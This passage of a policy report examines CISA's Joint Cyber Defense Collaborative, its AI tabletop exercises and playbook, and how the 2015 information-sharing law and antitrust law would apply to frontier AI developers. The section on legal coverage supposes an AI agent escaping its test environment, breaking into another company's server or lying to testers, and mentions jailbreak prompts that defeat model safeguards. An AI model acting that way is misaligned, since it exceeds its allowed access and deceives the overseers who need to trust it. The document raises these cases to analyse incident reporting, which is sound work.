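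The other reason for leaving was political. Conservatives had accused CISA of censorship over its work on election and pandemic disinformation. The JCDC had no part in that work. The CTI League was a volunteer group that had mostly protected hospitals from cyberattacks during the pandemic. In December 2023, its founders received death threats after media reports linked the league to the disinformation work. The league denied the charge. Its members said CISA offered them no support, and Goldstein did not dispute that CISA had failed to contact them.

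The league's work with CISA predated the JCDC, but it made JCDC participants warier of the agency. Silas Cutler, an analyst who took part in the JCDC independently, said CISA's silence made him hesitant to work with it again. An executive at a cyber intelligence firm said the episode led the company to scale back a deal to give CISA ransomware data. The firm kept sharing the same data with other agencies, so it evidently still saw a benefit in informing the government but objected to being publicly associated with CISA. Marc Rogers, a founder of the league, compared the situation to entering a battle without knowing whether your ally will turn up (Gedeon, 2024, *Cyber pros are giving up on a key government program*).

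Goldstein said CISA had seen no significant drop in participation. He and the critics could both be right, because a company can stay on the membership list and keep sending someone to meetings after its best analyst has stopped posting. Most of the critics spoke anonymously, and they may not have been typical of the JCDC's hundreds of members. Still, the JCDC depended heavily on people with their skills. Bryan Ware, a former CISA official who had since taken part from the industry side, wasn't surprised by the frustration but warned against a quick verdict on such difficult work.

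Federal officials also had complaints. At a public discussion that same week, Jeff King, the Treasury's principal deputy chief information officer, said the JCDC's remit was "still not fully clear to me as a decision maker." He thought it might be taking on too many initiatives. Jeff Spaeth, the deputy chief information security officer at the Department of Veterans Affairs, said the JCDC was in its infancy and wanted more detailed technical material from the companies. OODA Loop's *Under Fire, CISA’s JCDC Continues Astride with 2024 Priorities* reports their remarks, along with the view of Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, that CISA was effective on strategy but weaker at "having the experts around the table" for tactical work.

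So companies felt they were giving more than they got, while at least one agency wanted them to give more. Both complaints can be true, because a company that expects little in return has a reason to send only a summary and keep its detailed analysis for paying customers.

### The advisory committee's recommendations

CISA asked its advisory committee to review the JCDC that spring. In the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *CSAC March Quarterly Meeting Summary* (2024), Goldstein described the aim as voluntary collaboration that was "frictionless, high trust, and outcome oriented." A subcommittee heard from officials, trade groups and companies. The full committee met at West Point on 5 June and adopted three recommendations. The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria* reports that the vote was unanimous.

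Easterly (2024) accepted all three recommendations on 10 October in *Formal Response to Recommendations Provided on June 5, 2024*, but CISA had made uneven progress on them by then.

| The committee's request | CISA's position in October 2024 |
|---|---|
| Build daily work around actual or possible incidents, and treat policy as a sideline | CISA had opened new channels for priority incidents and begun a monthly dashboard showing members its current work |
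| Set clear criteria within 60 days for joining and staying; formalize the use of shared physical workspaces; bring in parts of other agencies that work with companies | CISA was still studying how it chose members, and promised to finish within 60 days of Easterly's acceptance |
| Build a "smart rolodex" of members and their skills, and test it in exercises at least twice a year | CISA was filling in a database of members' capabilities and had scheduled a test for a September exercise on AI |

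The committee's deadline for the membership criteria had passed in early August, and Easterly's reply effectively moved it to about December. She described how CISA might sort members into smaller communities, for example by the threats they could see or their role in protecting infrastructure. Her explanation did not cover the shared workspaces or the other agencies.

The smart rolodex of members' expertise could matter a lot in an emergency, because CISA staff cannot remember which of the JCDC's more than 300 members has an engineer who understands a particular pump controller. Easterly planned to collect this information through a better questionnaire for new members and research on existing ones. Someone then has to keep it current, and the JCDC lost more than 100 contractors in July 2025 when a contract lapsed, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

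The committee addressed only some of the complaints. It dealt with the unclear rules and the drift toward policy, and it wanted to speed up two-way sharing. It did not set a time limit for passing on an urgent tip, ask CISA to hire more technical staff or propose help for researchers facing threats. Chris Inglis, who sat on the subcommittee, had also helped design the original planning cell as a Solarium commissioner. According to the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee (2024), members from Google and Google Cloud attended in June, so some reviewers worked for a company that belonged to the JCDC.

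CISA's leaders admitted part of the problem at the meeting. Easterly said they were asking the government to respond, be transparent and add value every time, which "has not always been the case." Romans said it had been hard to get resources from the rest of CISA and from other agencies. The JCDC had no power to compel that help.

In September a House committee passed the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Act, which called for a charter, a 25-member advisory council chosen from participants, and performance measures. *Public-Private Cyber Collaboration Needs Enhanced Real-Time Data Sharing* (2024), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute, supported putting the JCDC into law. But it noted that the bill would not resolve members' complaint that CISA's guidance for their industries came too late or was hard to act on.

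### What federal auditors found

Federal auditors mostly examined programs related to the JCDC, so their findings apply to it only indirectly. The most relevant finding is one reported by FDD, which says the Government Accountability Office warned in June 2024 that unclear policy guidance and excessive classification were delaying the JCDC's distribution of information. If so, secrecy rules caused some of the delay, and more analysts would not have fixed that part.

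In September 2023, GAO recommended that CISA assess whether the government's mix of central and industry-specific channels was the best way to share threat information. It also recommended that the National Cyber Director's office define outcome measures for its sharing initiatives. The office agreed that such measures were missing but disputed the recommendation. CISA's lists of JCDC publications don't measure outcomes either, because the number of advisories doesn't show whether anyone was safer.

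The Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General found problems in two related CISA programs. In January 2024, the Inspector General reported that CISA offered water utilities many services but worked inconsistently with outside partners because it lacked formal arrangements (Government Executive, *CISA needs better collaboration with the EPA and water sector, watchdog says*, 2024). Later that year, the Inspector General published an audit of Automated Indicator Sharing, a CISA system that sends threat data between computers. The number of cyber threat indicators shared through the system fell 93% from 2020 to 2022 because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns (The Washington Times, 2024).

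That system is separate from the JCDC, but any small group could collapse as it did. A single contributor had supplied most of the data, and the program had little left when that contributor withdrew.

### Why a larger group can learn less

A new member helps the JCDC most when it sees something no other member does, as the industrial control companies did in 2022. A tenth cloud provider would add much less than the first, since both would see many of the same attacks. A member that posts a secret also has to trust every organization that can read it.

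The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. As an illustration, if each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking a message, independently of the others, a company that told five others would run about a 5% risk of a leak. With 19 recipients, the most a typical JCDC planning group would have, the risk would be about 17%. With 320, it would be about 96%. Real recipients vary a lot and the true rate could be far lower, but a sensible company would still say less to 320 organizations than to five.

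None of the critics POLITICO quoted blamed the number of members for their silence. But CISA acted as though size was a problem. It kept most joint efforts to 20 organizations or fewer, and Easterly's proposed communities would have divided the membership further. The best-regarded work on Ukraine also seems to have involved a small group, at least in CrowdStrike's case. The large membership was useful as a pool for choosing these groups and as an audience for their results.

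Small groups put everyone outside them at a disadvantage. A hospital outside the group has to wait for CISA to turn the discussion into an advisory, which may be too general for its needs. The trade-off therefore applies to each piece of information as well as to the membership as a whole. A company might tell five others how an attack works, tell 300 how to detect it and tell the public which update to install.

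### What this implies for six rival developers

A body of about six frontier developers would avoid some of the JCDC's trouble. Its members would know exactly who belonged, and each could send a named person whom the others already knew. Six organizations form only 15 pairs, compared with 51,360 among 321, so they could realistically build trust one relationship at a time, without a smart rolodex.

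Rivalry would be a much bigger problem for AI developers than for JCDC members. Easterly stressed how unusual it was to ask competing companies to share information, but many JCDC members don't compete with each other. A water utility, for example, loses nothing when a phone company learns of its break-in. Among six frontier developers, nearly every recipient of a warning would be a direct competitor. If they were warned that one company's unreleased model had gained a dangerous skill, they would also learn how far ahead that company was.

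Anonymity would not protect the company either. When CISA removes a member's name from a report, the source could be any of hundreds of organizations. In a group of six, each recipient would have at most five candidates to consider, and the details of the test would probably identify the right one. The developer might reasonably give the full results only to a government team, which would then tell the other developers what to check in their own models. That team would need the technical expertise to understand the results, and critics said the JCDC lacked that kind of expertise.

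A small group is also badly hurt when a member stops contributing. If five analysts stop contributing to a body of 300 organizations, the others can cover much of what they saw. If one of six developers stops, nobody else can report what its private models can do, and that developer may be the one with the emergency. It could remain on the membership list throughout, as some JCDC companies apparently did. The government would need to track what each developer contributed and give it enough in return that it had a reason to continue.

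Six developers would know their own models but not all the systems those models could damage. If a model found flaws in hospital equipment, they would need help from the manufacturer and probably some hospitals, none of which would belong to the group. A workable arrangement would probably limit the test results to very few people and keep a much larger list of companies ready to receive instructions. The JCDC had begun to build such a list, but in October 2024 CISA was still working out who should be on it and what each member could do.

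## The AI exercises and the AI playbook, 2024 to January 2025

By the summer of 2024, the JCDC was trying to add AI companies to the organizations it could call in an emergency. It had started JCDC.AI, a planning effort to bring together companies that build AI systems, companies that secure them, and infrastructure operators. JCDC.AI ran two tabletop exercises that year, and CISA drew on them for a playbook published in January 2025. CISA planned mainly for attacks and security flaws, and much less for emergencies caused by what a model has learned to do, with no attacker involved.

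### Two exercises

The first exercise took place on 13 June 2024, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), a notice to water utilities. Microsoft hosted it at its offices in Reston, Virginia. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on responding to AI security incidents. More than 50 AI specialists attended the four-hour exercise. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* put the number of companies at 15. The FBI, the NSA, the Defense Department and Cyber Command's National Mission Force took part, while the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

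CISA named 13 of the companies. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks had belonged to the JCDC since its launch. Cranium, HiddenLayer, Protect AI and Robust Intelligence were small firms that specialized in securing AI systems. The others were Cisco, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, OpenAI and Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests models.

OpenAI was the only company on the list whose main business was training frontier models. The list omitted Google and Anthropic, although Google was a founding member of JCDC. One or both may still have attended, because CISA said that "other leading technology firms" were also there, and CyberScoop's count allows for two more companies.

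CISA usually keeps its exercise scenarios secret, and at the time it disclosed only that participants had worked through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. Sandy Reback of Palo Alto Networks described a simulated "compromise of a critical AI system." Romans, the JCDC's head, said the incident covered the "threats we are seeing now," according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Kyle Wilhoit, also of Palo Alto Networks, said the group had speculated about how attackers might use AI in the future. But the exercise itself was evidently about the attacks of 2024, not about a model with unprecedented abilities.

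Scale AI hosted another exercise later that year at its new headquarters in San Francisco. This was probably the September exercise that Easterly mentioned in her reply to the advisory committee. More than 90 people attended, including some from banks and other financial firms. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to test a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were already using AI.

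It is harder to tell which developers attended the San Francisco exercise. Scale AI wrote that "leading AI companies" were there but did not name them, and Cisco confirmed only its own attendance. CISA's announcement of the playbook included praise from Stability AI, which makes image-generating models, but nothing from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. A rehearsal for a capability emergency would need all the frontier developers to take part, and there is no good evidence that the JCDC had brought them together by the end of 2024.

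### What the participants learned

Romans told Axios that the Reston exercise had helped CISA work out whom to call at a company when something happened to an AI system, and helped companies work out whom to call in government. This was the most practical result, and a modest but real gain, since the advisory committee had complained that same month about how little CISA knew of its members' skills.

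Romans also wanted participants to agree on their vocabulary. He told CyberScoop that some of the AI companies were new to this kind of work and that CISA was introducing them to firms that had been in the JCDC for years. The two groups could easily misunderstand each other. A bank's security team that hears of an attack on a model may picture a break-in, while the developer may mean that a user got a chatbot to break its rules. Romans defined an AI-related cyber incident broadly, so that it could involve a threat to an AI system itself or to another system that an AI had created.

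The companies' published comments are not much help in judging the exercises, because they are nearly all praise and most appeared in CISA's own press release. A participant from Cisco drew somewhat more substantial lessons. The participant thought companies needed a fast and secure way to exchange information, and warned that attackers were increasingly targeting the open-source models and code libraries from which other firms build their products, a problem similar to the one Log4j had posed.

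Lucas, an AI security specialist who had supported JCDC.AI from early on, gave his reaction in a short post, *Thoughts*. He thought CISA had run the exercise very well and should hold more. But he found "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve all at once. A single group might contain a company's suppliers, customers and competitors, and a company that would gladly tell the Justice Department about a break-in might not want to tell the Defense Department. He said he could imagine working with any of the organizations present, but struggled to define a rule for telling all of them the same thing.

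Lucas also suspected that companies already had enough ways to share information, and that they kept quiet because the risks of sharing seemed greater than the benefits. If he was right, a clearer procedure would do little to persuade a developer that feared embarrassment, lawsuits or helping a rival. CISA would have to offer the company something it badly wanted in return.

Lucas also questioned whether AI incidents needed their own procedures. Participants had told Axios that an attack on an AI system would require a different playbook from the usual hack. Lucas's first impression was that AI is a technique that hospitals, banks and security teams would each absorb into their existing incident procedures. Scale AI took a middle position. It thought a model's security depends partly on how the developer trains and tests it, but that traditional cybersecurity has the most to offer where a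 company connects the model to its ordinary data and software.

### What CISA asks companies to share

CISA had promised the playbook by the end of 2024 but published it on 14 January 2025, six days before a new president took office. CISA credited about 150 specialists who had taken part in the two exercises. It also changed the title from *AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook* to *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which better describes the playbook's scope.

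The playbook is for companies that develop, provide, or use AI, and following it is voluntary. CISA wrote in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) that it was not imposing requirements or changing anyone's existing legal duties. Anyone can send information by email, including companies that don't belong to the JCDC.

CISA wants some of this information before anything has gone wrong. It asks JCDC members to report malicious activity and trends they have noticed, and to share their threat assessments and reports they are about to publish. For example, a developer that found a criminal group using its chatbot to write fraudulent emails could send CISA a draft of its report a week before publication, along with details it planned to leave out. JCDC members did something similar during the Log4j response, so CISA is asking AI companies to adopt a practice that has already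 worked.

The playbook also invites AI specialists to suggest technical meetings, write up incidents for others to learn from, and tell the JCDC which AI problems to prioritize. The last could matter most in the long run, because the JCDC plans for only a few risks each year and a developer that spotted a new danger early could use this route to request a plan for it.

When an incident or vulnerability is found, CISA asks for much more information and provides a detachable checklist of about 60 items under nine headings. Companies may send a report before they have all the answers, and CISA urges them to share "early and often" because the cause of an AI security problem can be hard to find.

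### A worked example: stolen weights

Suppose a developer has finished training a model but has not released it. The model's weights, the many billions of numbers set during training, largely determine what it can do. They are stored as computer files, so anyone who copies them and has suitable hardware can run the model, and the developer can't monitor that copy or switch it off.

The developer's security team finds that an intruder has copied the full set of weights to a rented server. The intruder got in through a contractor's account, using a stolen password and a previously unknown flaw in the company's remote-access software. The table shows how the developer might fill in CISA's checklist. The answers are invented, and the middle column condenses CISA's list.

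| Heading | What CISA asks for | What the developer might write |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Whether this is an incident, an attempted attack, scanning, suspicious activity or a vulnerability; whether the information is first-hand, non-public and confirmed | Confirmed incident; first-hand; not public |
| First detection | How the attacker got in and how the company noticed, with network addresses, file fingerprints and times | Contractor's stolen password; alarm over a very large outgoing transfer; address of the server that received the files |
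| System and network vulnerabilities | Flaws that attackers are using, other flaws that worry the company, and public demonstrations of them | Unknown flaw in the remote-access software; details to follow separately |
| Affected AI artifacts and systems | The model's name, version, task, architecture, training data, origin and stage of development; connected platforms, code libraries and hardware | Model name and version; fully trained but unreleased; hardware needed to run it |
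| Affected users or victims | Who and where they are, how many, what they lost and how serious the harm is; outside systems the model could reach | The developer itself; the complete weights; "severe"; no outside systems |
| Broader impacts | The attacker's movements inside the network; effects on the business, its suppliers, infrastructure and the federal government | Moved from the contractor's account to model storage; other users of the remote-access software may be at risk |
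| Mitigations | What the company has done, and whether it is accepting, avoiding or transferring the risk | Closed the account and changed passwords; cannot recover the copy |
| Attribution | The attacker's identity, tools and techniques; the defenses they evaded; attempts to hide; how sure the company is | Unknown; deleted some logs; resembles a known group, but this is speculative |
| Technical data | How the attacker used their tools; overlap with earlier attacks; any malicious prompt and the model's response | Copy of the intruder's program; no prompt, because the intruder took the files directly |

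CISA makes one exception for especially sensitive material. If the developer has a working demonstration of the software flaw that is not yet public, it should send the demonstration through the agency's separate vulnerability-reporting page.

The developer can answer most of these questions, because the theft was in many ways an ordinary break-in. Only about ten of the 60 items are specific to AI, such as those about the model's architecture or a malicious prompt. Many of the others could be used in a report about stolen bank records. This fits Lucas's suspicion that AI incidents would not need a completely separate procedure.

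But the checklist has no item for what the model can do, which may be the most important fact in this case. If testers had just found that the model could break into widely used software, the thief could now use it to do so, and defenders across the country would need to know. The closest item is "model task," which a developer might answer for a general-purpose model with "writes text and code." The developer could attach its test results, since CISA welcomes any information a company chooses to share, but it would have to think of doing so in the middle of a crisis, perhaps over its lawyers' objections.

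The mitigation items are also a poor fit. CISA gives rolling back or updating a model as an example of a repair. That makes sense if an attacker has tampered with the model, but it would do nothing about a copy on someone else's computer.

### What happens to the report

The developer would be wise to report through CISA's encrypted web form, since the intruder may still be reading the company's email. The usual email to its JCDC representative need only mention that a report is waiting. The developer might mark the report TLP:AMBER+STRICT to keep it inside CISA until the developer agrees to wider sharing.

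CISA would start with triage. The government gains more from this step than the developer does, because it learns of a theft that the company might otherwise have kept secret for weeks, while the developer gets little beyond a contact. CISA's fact sheet sets no deadline for triage. A delay of months, like the one POLITICO reported in a ransomware case, would make reporting the theft almost worthless to a company trying to find its weights.

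During analysis, CISA would compare the developer's evidence with reports from other organizations. Suppose a chip designer had seen traffic to the same rented server a week earlier. The government could then tell that the theft was part of a campaign against the AI industry, and the developer would have a better idea of who had stolen from it and whether they were likely to try again.

CISA would also remove the developer's name, though rivals could probably guess it. It would add what other agencies and members knew, which could be very useful. For example, the FBI or the NSA might know who had rented the server, though they might be unwilling to tell employees without security clearances.

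The optional step, further collaboration, would probably help the developer most. CISA could open a small channel with the developer, the maker of the remote-access software and the cloud company that owned the rented server. If the weights were still on the server, the cloud company might be able to lock the thief out within hours. The software maker could start on a fix. CISA would see the evidence as it came in and could judge whether other companies were in danger.

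The agency would then choose from a list of defensive actions. It could notify other victims, share ways of detecting the intruder, or work with companies to disrupt the servers the intruder was using. It could also publish an advisory about the flaw in the remote-access software. The advisory would benefit the public more than the developer, which had already closed the hole.

These steps would do a lot to prevent another theft but much less about the model already stolen. If the thief ran it on computers rented from a cloud company in the JCDC, that company might find it and shut it down. If the thief ran it in a private data center abroad, American companies could only prepare for attacks that used it, and to prepare well they would need the results of the developer's tests.

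### The protections CISA cites

CISA points to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for the legal protections that can cover a developer's report like this one. Companies that share information in the way the law requires keep any legal privilege over it. The law also protects proprietary information, exempts shared information from federal and state freedom of information requests, and bars regulators from using it in enforcement. Companies that share through the official Homeland Security process also get protection from liability.

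These protections apply only to cyber threat indicators and to defensive measures, such as a rule for blocking an attack. The address of the rented server and the intruder's program would almost certainly qualify, but a description of the model's architecture or the results of its safety tests might not. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise the developer to send the evidence about the intruder promptly and hold back what it knows about the model.

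### Where the playbook stops

CISA put AI safety, including risks to human life, health, property and the environment, "outside the intended scope" of the playbook. It also excluded questions of fairness and ethics. It wrote that companies should address dangers to life or property promptly under their own procedures, but did not suggest another agency to contact.

This boundary is hard to apply because a cyberattack can also put lives at risk. If an intruder altered a model that helps doctors read scans, the hospital would face both a security incident and a danger to patients. The sensible reading is that it should report the intruder to the JCDC and protect its patients through its usual medical channels. Hospitals have such channels and their own regulators, but a frontier developer that found a dangerous ability in its own model might have only its internal policy to follow.

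Some test results would still fit on the checklist. A tester might find a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards and makes it write malicious software. The developer could report this as a vulnerability, and CISA asks for the prompt and the model's response. If the model found a flaw in a popular database program during testing, the developer could report that through the page for unpublished vulnerabilities.

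The checklist works less well for reporting a model's ability to find flaws. Suppose the model could find such flaws in almost any program it examined. The developer could report each flaw separately, but no item covers the thousands more that would probably follow. The problem starts with the first heading, where CISA asks whether the report is about an incident, an attempted attack, scanning, suspicious activity or a vulnerability. A capability jump without an attacker is none of the first four, and it is a vulnerability only under a very loose definition of the word.

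The developer could ignore the headings and email CISA. That would be better than saying nothing, and a capable official would surely see why it mattered. But CISA's analysts would have no malicious addresses to compare and no intruder to trace. The agency's fact sheet also has no steps for deciding who else to tell about an unreleased model, so the analysts would have to improvise, which a playbook should prevent.

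All of this was deliberate, since CISA wrote the playbook for the cybersecurity work that Congress had assigned it. Most participants in the two exercises came to discuss securing AI systems, and the playbook would probably help them with a break-in like the one in the example.

### Keeping it current

CISA called the playbook a "living document," and Easterly said the agency would update it regularly as AI changed. CISA asked JCDC members to build the playbook into their own incident procedures and to suggest improvements by email.

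CISA's website gives a small reason to doubt that the agency was keeping the playbook up to date. In September 2025, eight months after the playbook came out, CISA still promised on its web page about the exercises to incorporate their lessons into a future playbook. The page offered the scenario from the Reston exercise but not the one from San Francisco. An outdated page does not prove that CISA had neglected the playbook itself. Outsiders also could not easily tell whether companies were using the playbook, because a developer that reported stolen weights would have strong reasons to mark the report confidential.

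## Lost staff and lapsing legal protection, 2025 to 2026

The playbook assumed that CISA would have staff to read developers' reports and that the law would protect developers who sent them, but neither was certain by the end of 2025. The JCDC lost most of its support contractors in July, and the 2015 information-sharing law, which the playbook cites for its legal protections, expired on 30 September. Congress has since extended the law three times, each time by less than a year.

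### How the JCDC lost its contractors

The JCDC had a small federal staff and relied on ICF, a consulting and technology firm, for much of its daily work. ICF's contract expired on 25 July 2025. One anonymous source familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive that the JCDC went from more than 100 ICF contractors to 10, and a second anonymous source confirmed a loss of more than 100.

The contractors wrote memos, arranged meetings and helped CISA keep in touch with more than 100 other federal agencies. The JCDC's partnerships team had only a few federal employees to deal with them all. This work matters in an emergency, when somebody has to know which official to call and get the right companies into the same conversation.

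The contract seems to have lapsed because of paperwork. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, required her office to approve nearly every contract in the department. A one-year extension for ICF was awaiting that approval, reportedly with more than a thousand similar requests. CISA could pay the last ten contractors from emergency funds, two weeks at a time, until 30 September. CISA said it was taking steps to protect its operations but declined to describe them.

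CISA as a whole lost about a third of its staff over roughly the same period. Errol Weiss, the security chief of the health industry's ISAC, said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation* that meetings with federal staff had become rarer and that the remaining staff were taking part less.

More recent evidence also suggests a decline. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange intelligence. He said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that CISA was issuing fewer alerts because of lower staffing and funding. JCDC members help write many of CISA's publications, so the JCDC's output has probably fallen too, though Daniel's remark is only indirect evidence of that.

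CISA can still act when it doesn't need companies' cooperation. In June 2026 it ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous software flaws in as little as three days. The White House also gave it a role in running Gold Eagle. CISA therefore kept its legal powers but lost many of the staff who worked with companies, and it would need both in a capability emergency.

### What the 2015 law covers

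The 2015 information-sharing law allows a company to share defensive measures and cyber threat indicators for a cybersecurity purpose, even if another law would forbid it. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) section describes an indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" any of these:

- malicious reconnaissance, such as probing a network for weak points
- a security vulnerability, a way to exploit one, or a way to get past a security control
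- a way to trick a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- malicious command and control, meaning unauthorized remote access to a computer or use of it
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of what the attacker took
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it

A security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control, even if nobody is attacking. A cybersecurity threat must be an "action" on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorized effort to harm that system or its data. Several of the hard cases for AI developers depend on this difference.

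Companies must also secure the information and remove personal details not directly related to the threat, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A company reporting a stolen password, for example, could usually describe the theft without naming the employee who lost it.

A company that follows these rules gets several protections.

| Protection | What the law does | Main conditions |
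|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must promptly dismiss claims against a company for sharing or receiving the information, or for monitoring computer systems as the law allows | If the company shares with the federal government, it must use the Homeland Security channel or fit an exception |
| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help each other with a threat | The aim must be to prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat; competitive plans, prices and customer lists are off limits |
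| Public records | Federal, state and local agencies must withhold the information from the public | The company must have shared it under the law |
| Regulatory use | Agencies at every level may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities | Agencies may still use it to inform cybersecurity rules |
| Privilege and trade secrets | The company does not give up existing legal protection by sharing | The company must label information as proprietary to have the government treat it that way |

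Under the U.S. Code, the protection against lawsuits covers only monitoring computer systems and sharing or receiving indicators and defensive measures. If a developer tells CISA that intruders have stolen its customers' data, the customers can't sue over the report, but they can still sue over the weak security that let the intruders in.

A company's legal protection also depends on how it sends the information. The Homeland Security channel accepts emails, web forms and automated feeds. The U.S. Code makes an exception for follow-up conversations about an indicator the company has already shared, so a cautious JCDC member would submit a short report first and discuss it on Slack afterward. Information shared in other ways still gets some protection, but the Homeland Security channel offers more, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute. A developer that emailed its evidence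 only to the NSA could lose its protection from lawsuits.

The President can open a similar channel at an agency other than the Defense Department or the NSA, but must notify Congress at least 30 days beforehand. A channel opened this way would come too late for an emergency that had already begun.

The law also gives some legal weight to markings such as TLP:RED, because the U.S. Code requires recipients to obey lawful restrictions the sender places on an indicator. But a company that shares information gains no right to similar information in return, which many JCDC members had wanted, and the law gives the government no power to demand information.

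### A separate rule for meetings

Officials who bring companies together for joint advice also have to consider the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which generally requires an advisory group to have a charter, announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. An agency can close a meeting to protect trade secrets or classified material, but it has to take formal steps first and normally gives 15 days' notice. These rules make it harder for industry to write policy in secret, but they are poorly suited to discussions of a flaw that nobody has fixed.

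The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) solved this problem for many years. The Department of Homeland Security created it in 2006 and used a legal power to exempt it from the 1972 act, so officials and infrastructure companies could meet privately and agree on recommendations. CIPAC did not protect them from lawsuits or antitrust claims.

The department reportedly ended CIPAC in March 2025. By early 2026 it was reportedly preparing a successor called ANCHOR, whose value to companies would depend on whether its charter included the same exemption.

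The JCDC could do much of its work without CIPAC, because analysts who exchange facts about an attack are not usually giving joint advice, and neither is a company that offers only its own opinion. Losing CIPAC matters more for policy questions. CISA had kept those out of the JCDC and sent them to the Sector Coordinating Councils, which met officials under CIPAC. If officials wanted six frontier developers to recommend jointly whether one of them should restrict a model, then without an exemption they would have to consult each developer separately, follow the slower public procedure, or risk a legal challenge.

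### What a frontier developer could share

The 2015 law does not specifically address AI (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). How it applies to frontier developers therefore depends on its general definitions, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about some cases.

The law most clearly protects a developer that shares an attacker's address, because the address helps identify the intrusion. In the earlier example of stolen weights, the developer could send the rented server's address to CISA and to its rivals, who could check whether the same server had contacted their own networks.

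The law's list includes security vulnerabilities, so it also covers one that an AI found and nobody has exploited. If a developer's model discovered a flaw in a popular database program during testing, the developer could share a description of the flaw and probably a working demonstration. It would be harder to argue that the model's design was "necessary" to describe a bug in somebody else's software.

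The 2015 law would not cancel the developer's contracts, so if it had promised the database company to keep flaws secret for 90 days, that promise would still apply. The developer would also need to check where it was sending the report. National Law Review (2026) found that, as of July 2026, the government had not explained which confidentiality protections applied to vulnerabilities sent to Gold Eagle.

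The 2015 law may or may not cover the result of a dangerous-capability test when the danger is to computers. Suppose an unreleased model breaks into 30 of 40 test networks without human help. The law would probably cover the methods it used, because they show how to exploit vulnerabilities. It is less clear that the law covers the score of 30 out of 40. A developer could call the score an attribute of a cybersecurity threat, but a threat has to be an action, and the only actions so far are authorized tests on the developer's own machines. A careful lawyer might let the developer share the methods under the law but ask for a separate confidentiality agreement before sending the score, even though the score may be what officials most need to see.

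The law almost certainly does not cover a test result showing that the model can help a novice make a pathogen, because the danger is to people and the law's definitions concern computers and data. The government may use an indicator it has received to respond to a specific threat of death, including from a weapon of mass destruction. But that rule only governs what officials may do with an indicator, and does not make a biological test result count as an indicator.

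The same problem could affect prompts that get past a model's safeguards. CISA's checklist asks for malicious prompts, but the law defines a security control as something that protects an information system or its data. A prompt that exposed other users' conversations would probably count as defeating a security control, but one that got the model to explain how to make nerve gas might not, because the safeguard it defeated was protecting the public rather than the system or its data.

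Daniel thinks the law's existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI. But he told Roll Call that Congress should still update them, for example to cover distillation attacks, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a copy. The law does not treat a breach of consumer terms of service by itself as a cybersecurity threat, so a developer might struggle to show that a customer who did this was an attacker.

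The law would only partly protect an account of misconduct by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision. If an agent escaped its test environment and broke into another company's server, the way it escaped, the flaw it exploited and the harm it caused would all fit the law's definition, because it does not require a human attacker. The developer's internal emails about earlier warning signs would be much harder to fit. If the agent had only lied to its testers, without accessing any system it wasn't allowed to use, there might be no cybersecurity threat to report.

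The developer would also have to consider the legal consequences of reporting. The company whose server the agent broke into could still sue. Regulators cannot use the report against the developer's lawful activities, but the break-in might not have been lawful. The 2015 law also allows the government to use indicators to prosecute computer fraud. A conviction would usually require proof of intent, which might be hard to establish for an accident in testing. Even so, most companies would want a lawyer to review the report before sending it, which could take a day or more when other potential victims had only hours.

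### Could rivals agree to delay a release?

The law helps least when a developer proposes that it and its rivals delay a release. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into most hospital networks and knows that two rivals are weeks away from releasing similar models. It proposes that all three wait a month so that hospitals can update their software.

The antitrust exemption covers help in preventing or mitigating a cybersecurity threat, so the developer's lawyers could try to apply it to a month's delay, which might well protect hospitals. But the law does not permit boycotts or the exchange of "information regarding future competitive planning," and a plan to release a product in three weeks, or to hold it back for a month, is surely competitive planning. The exemption would therefore let the developers exchange details of the hospitals' flaws but not promise each other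 to wait.

Outside the exemption, the proposal's legality would depend on ordinary antitrust law, mainly section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. For most others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement by leading rivals to hold back new products looks like a limit on output, to which courts are usually hostile. The developers' best hope would be to persuade a court to examine the effects of a short delay tied to a specific technical danger.

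The AI developers could not defend their delay simply by arguing that it made people safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defense because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. The developers might reply that their delay would improve the market by giving customers products they could trust. That is a better argument, but they would be making it in court after they had already taken the legal risk.

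Encouragement from officials wouldn't remove the risk either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies said federal officials had known about and approved their efforts to support gasoline prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. A call from the White House might make the Justice Department less likely to prosecute the AI developers, but it would not prevent a customer from suing them for three times its losses.

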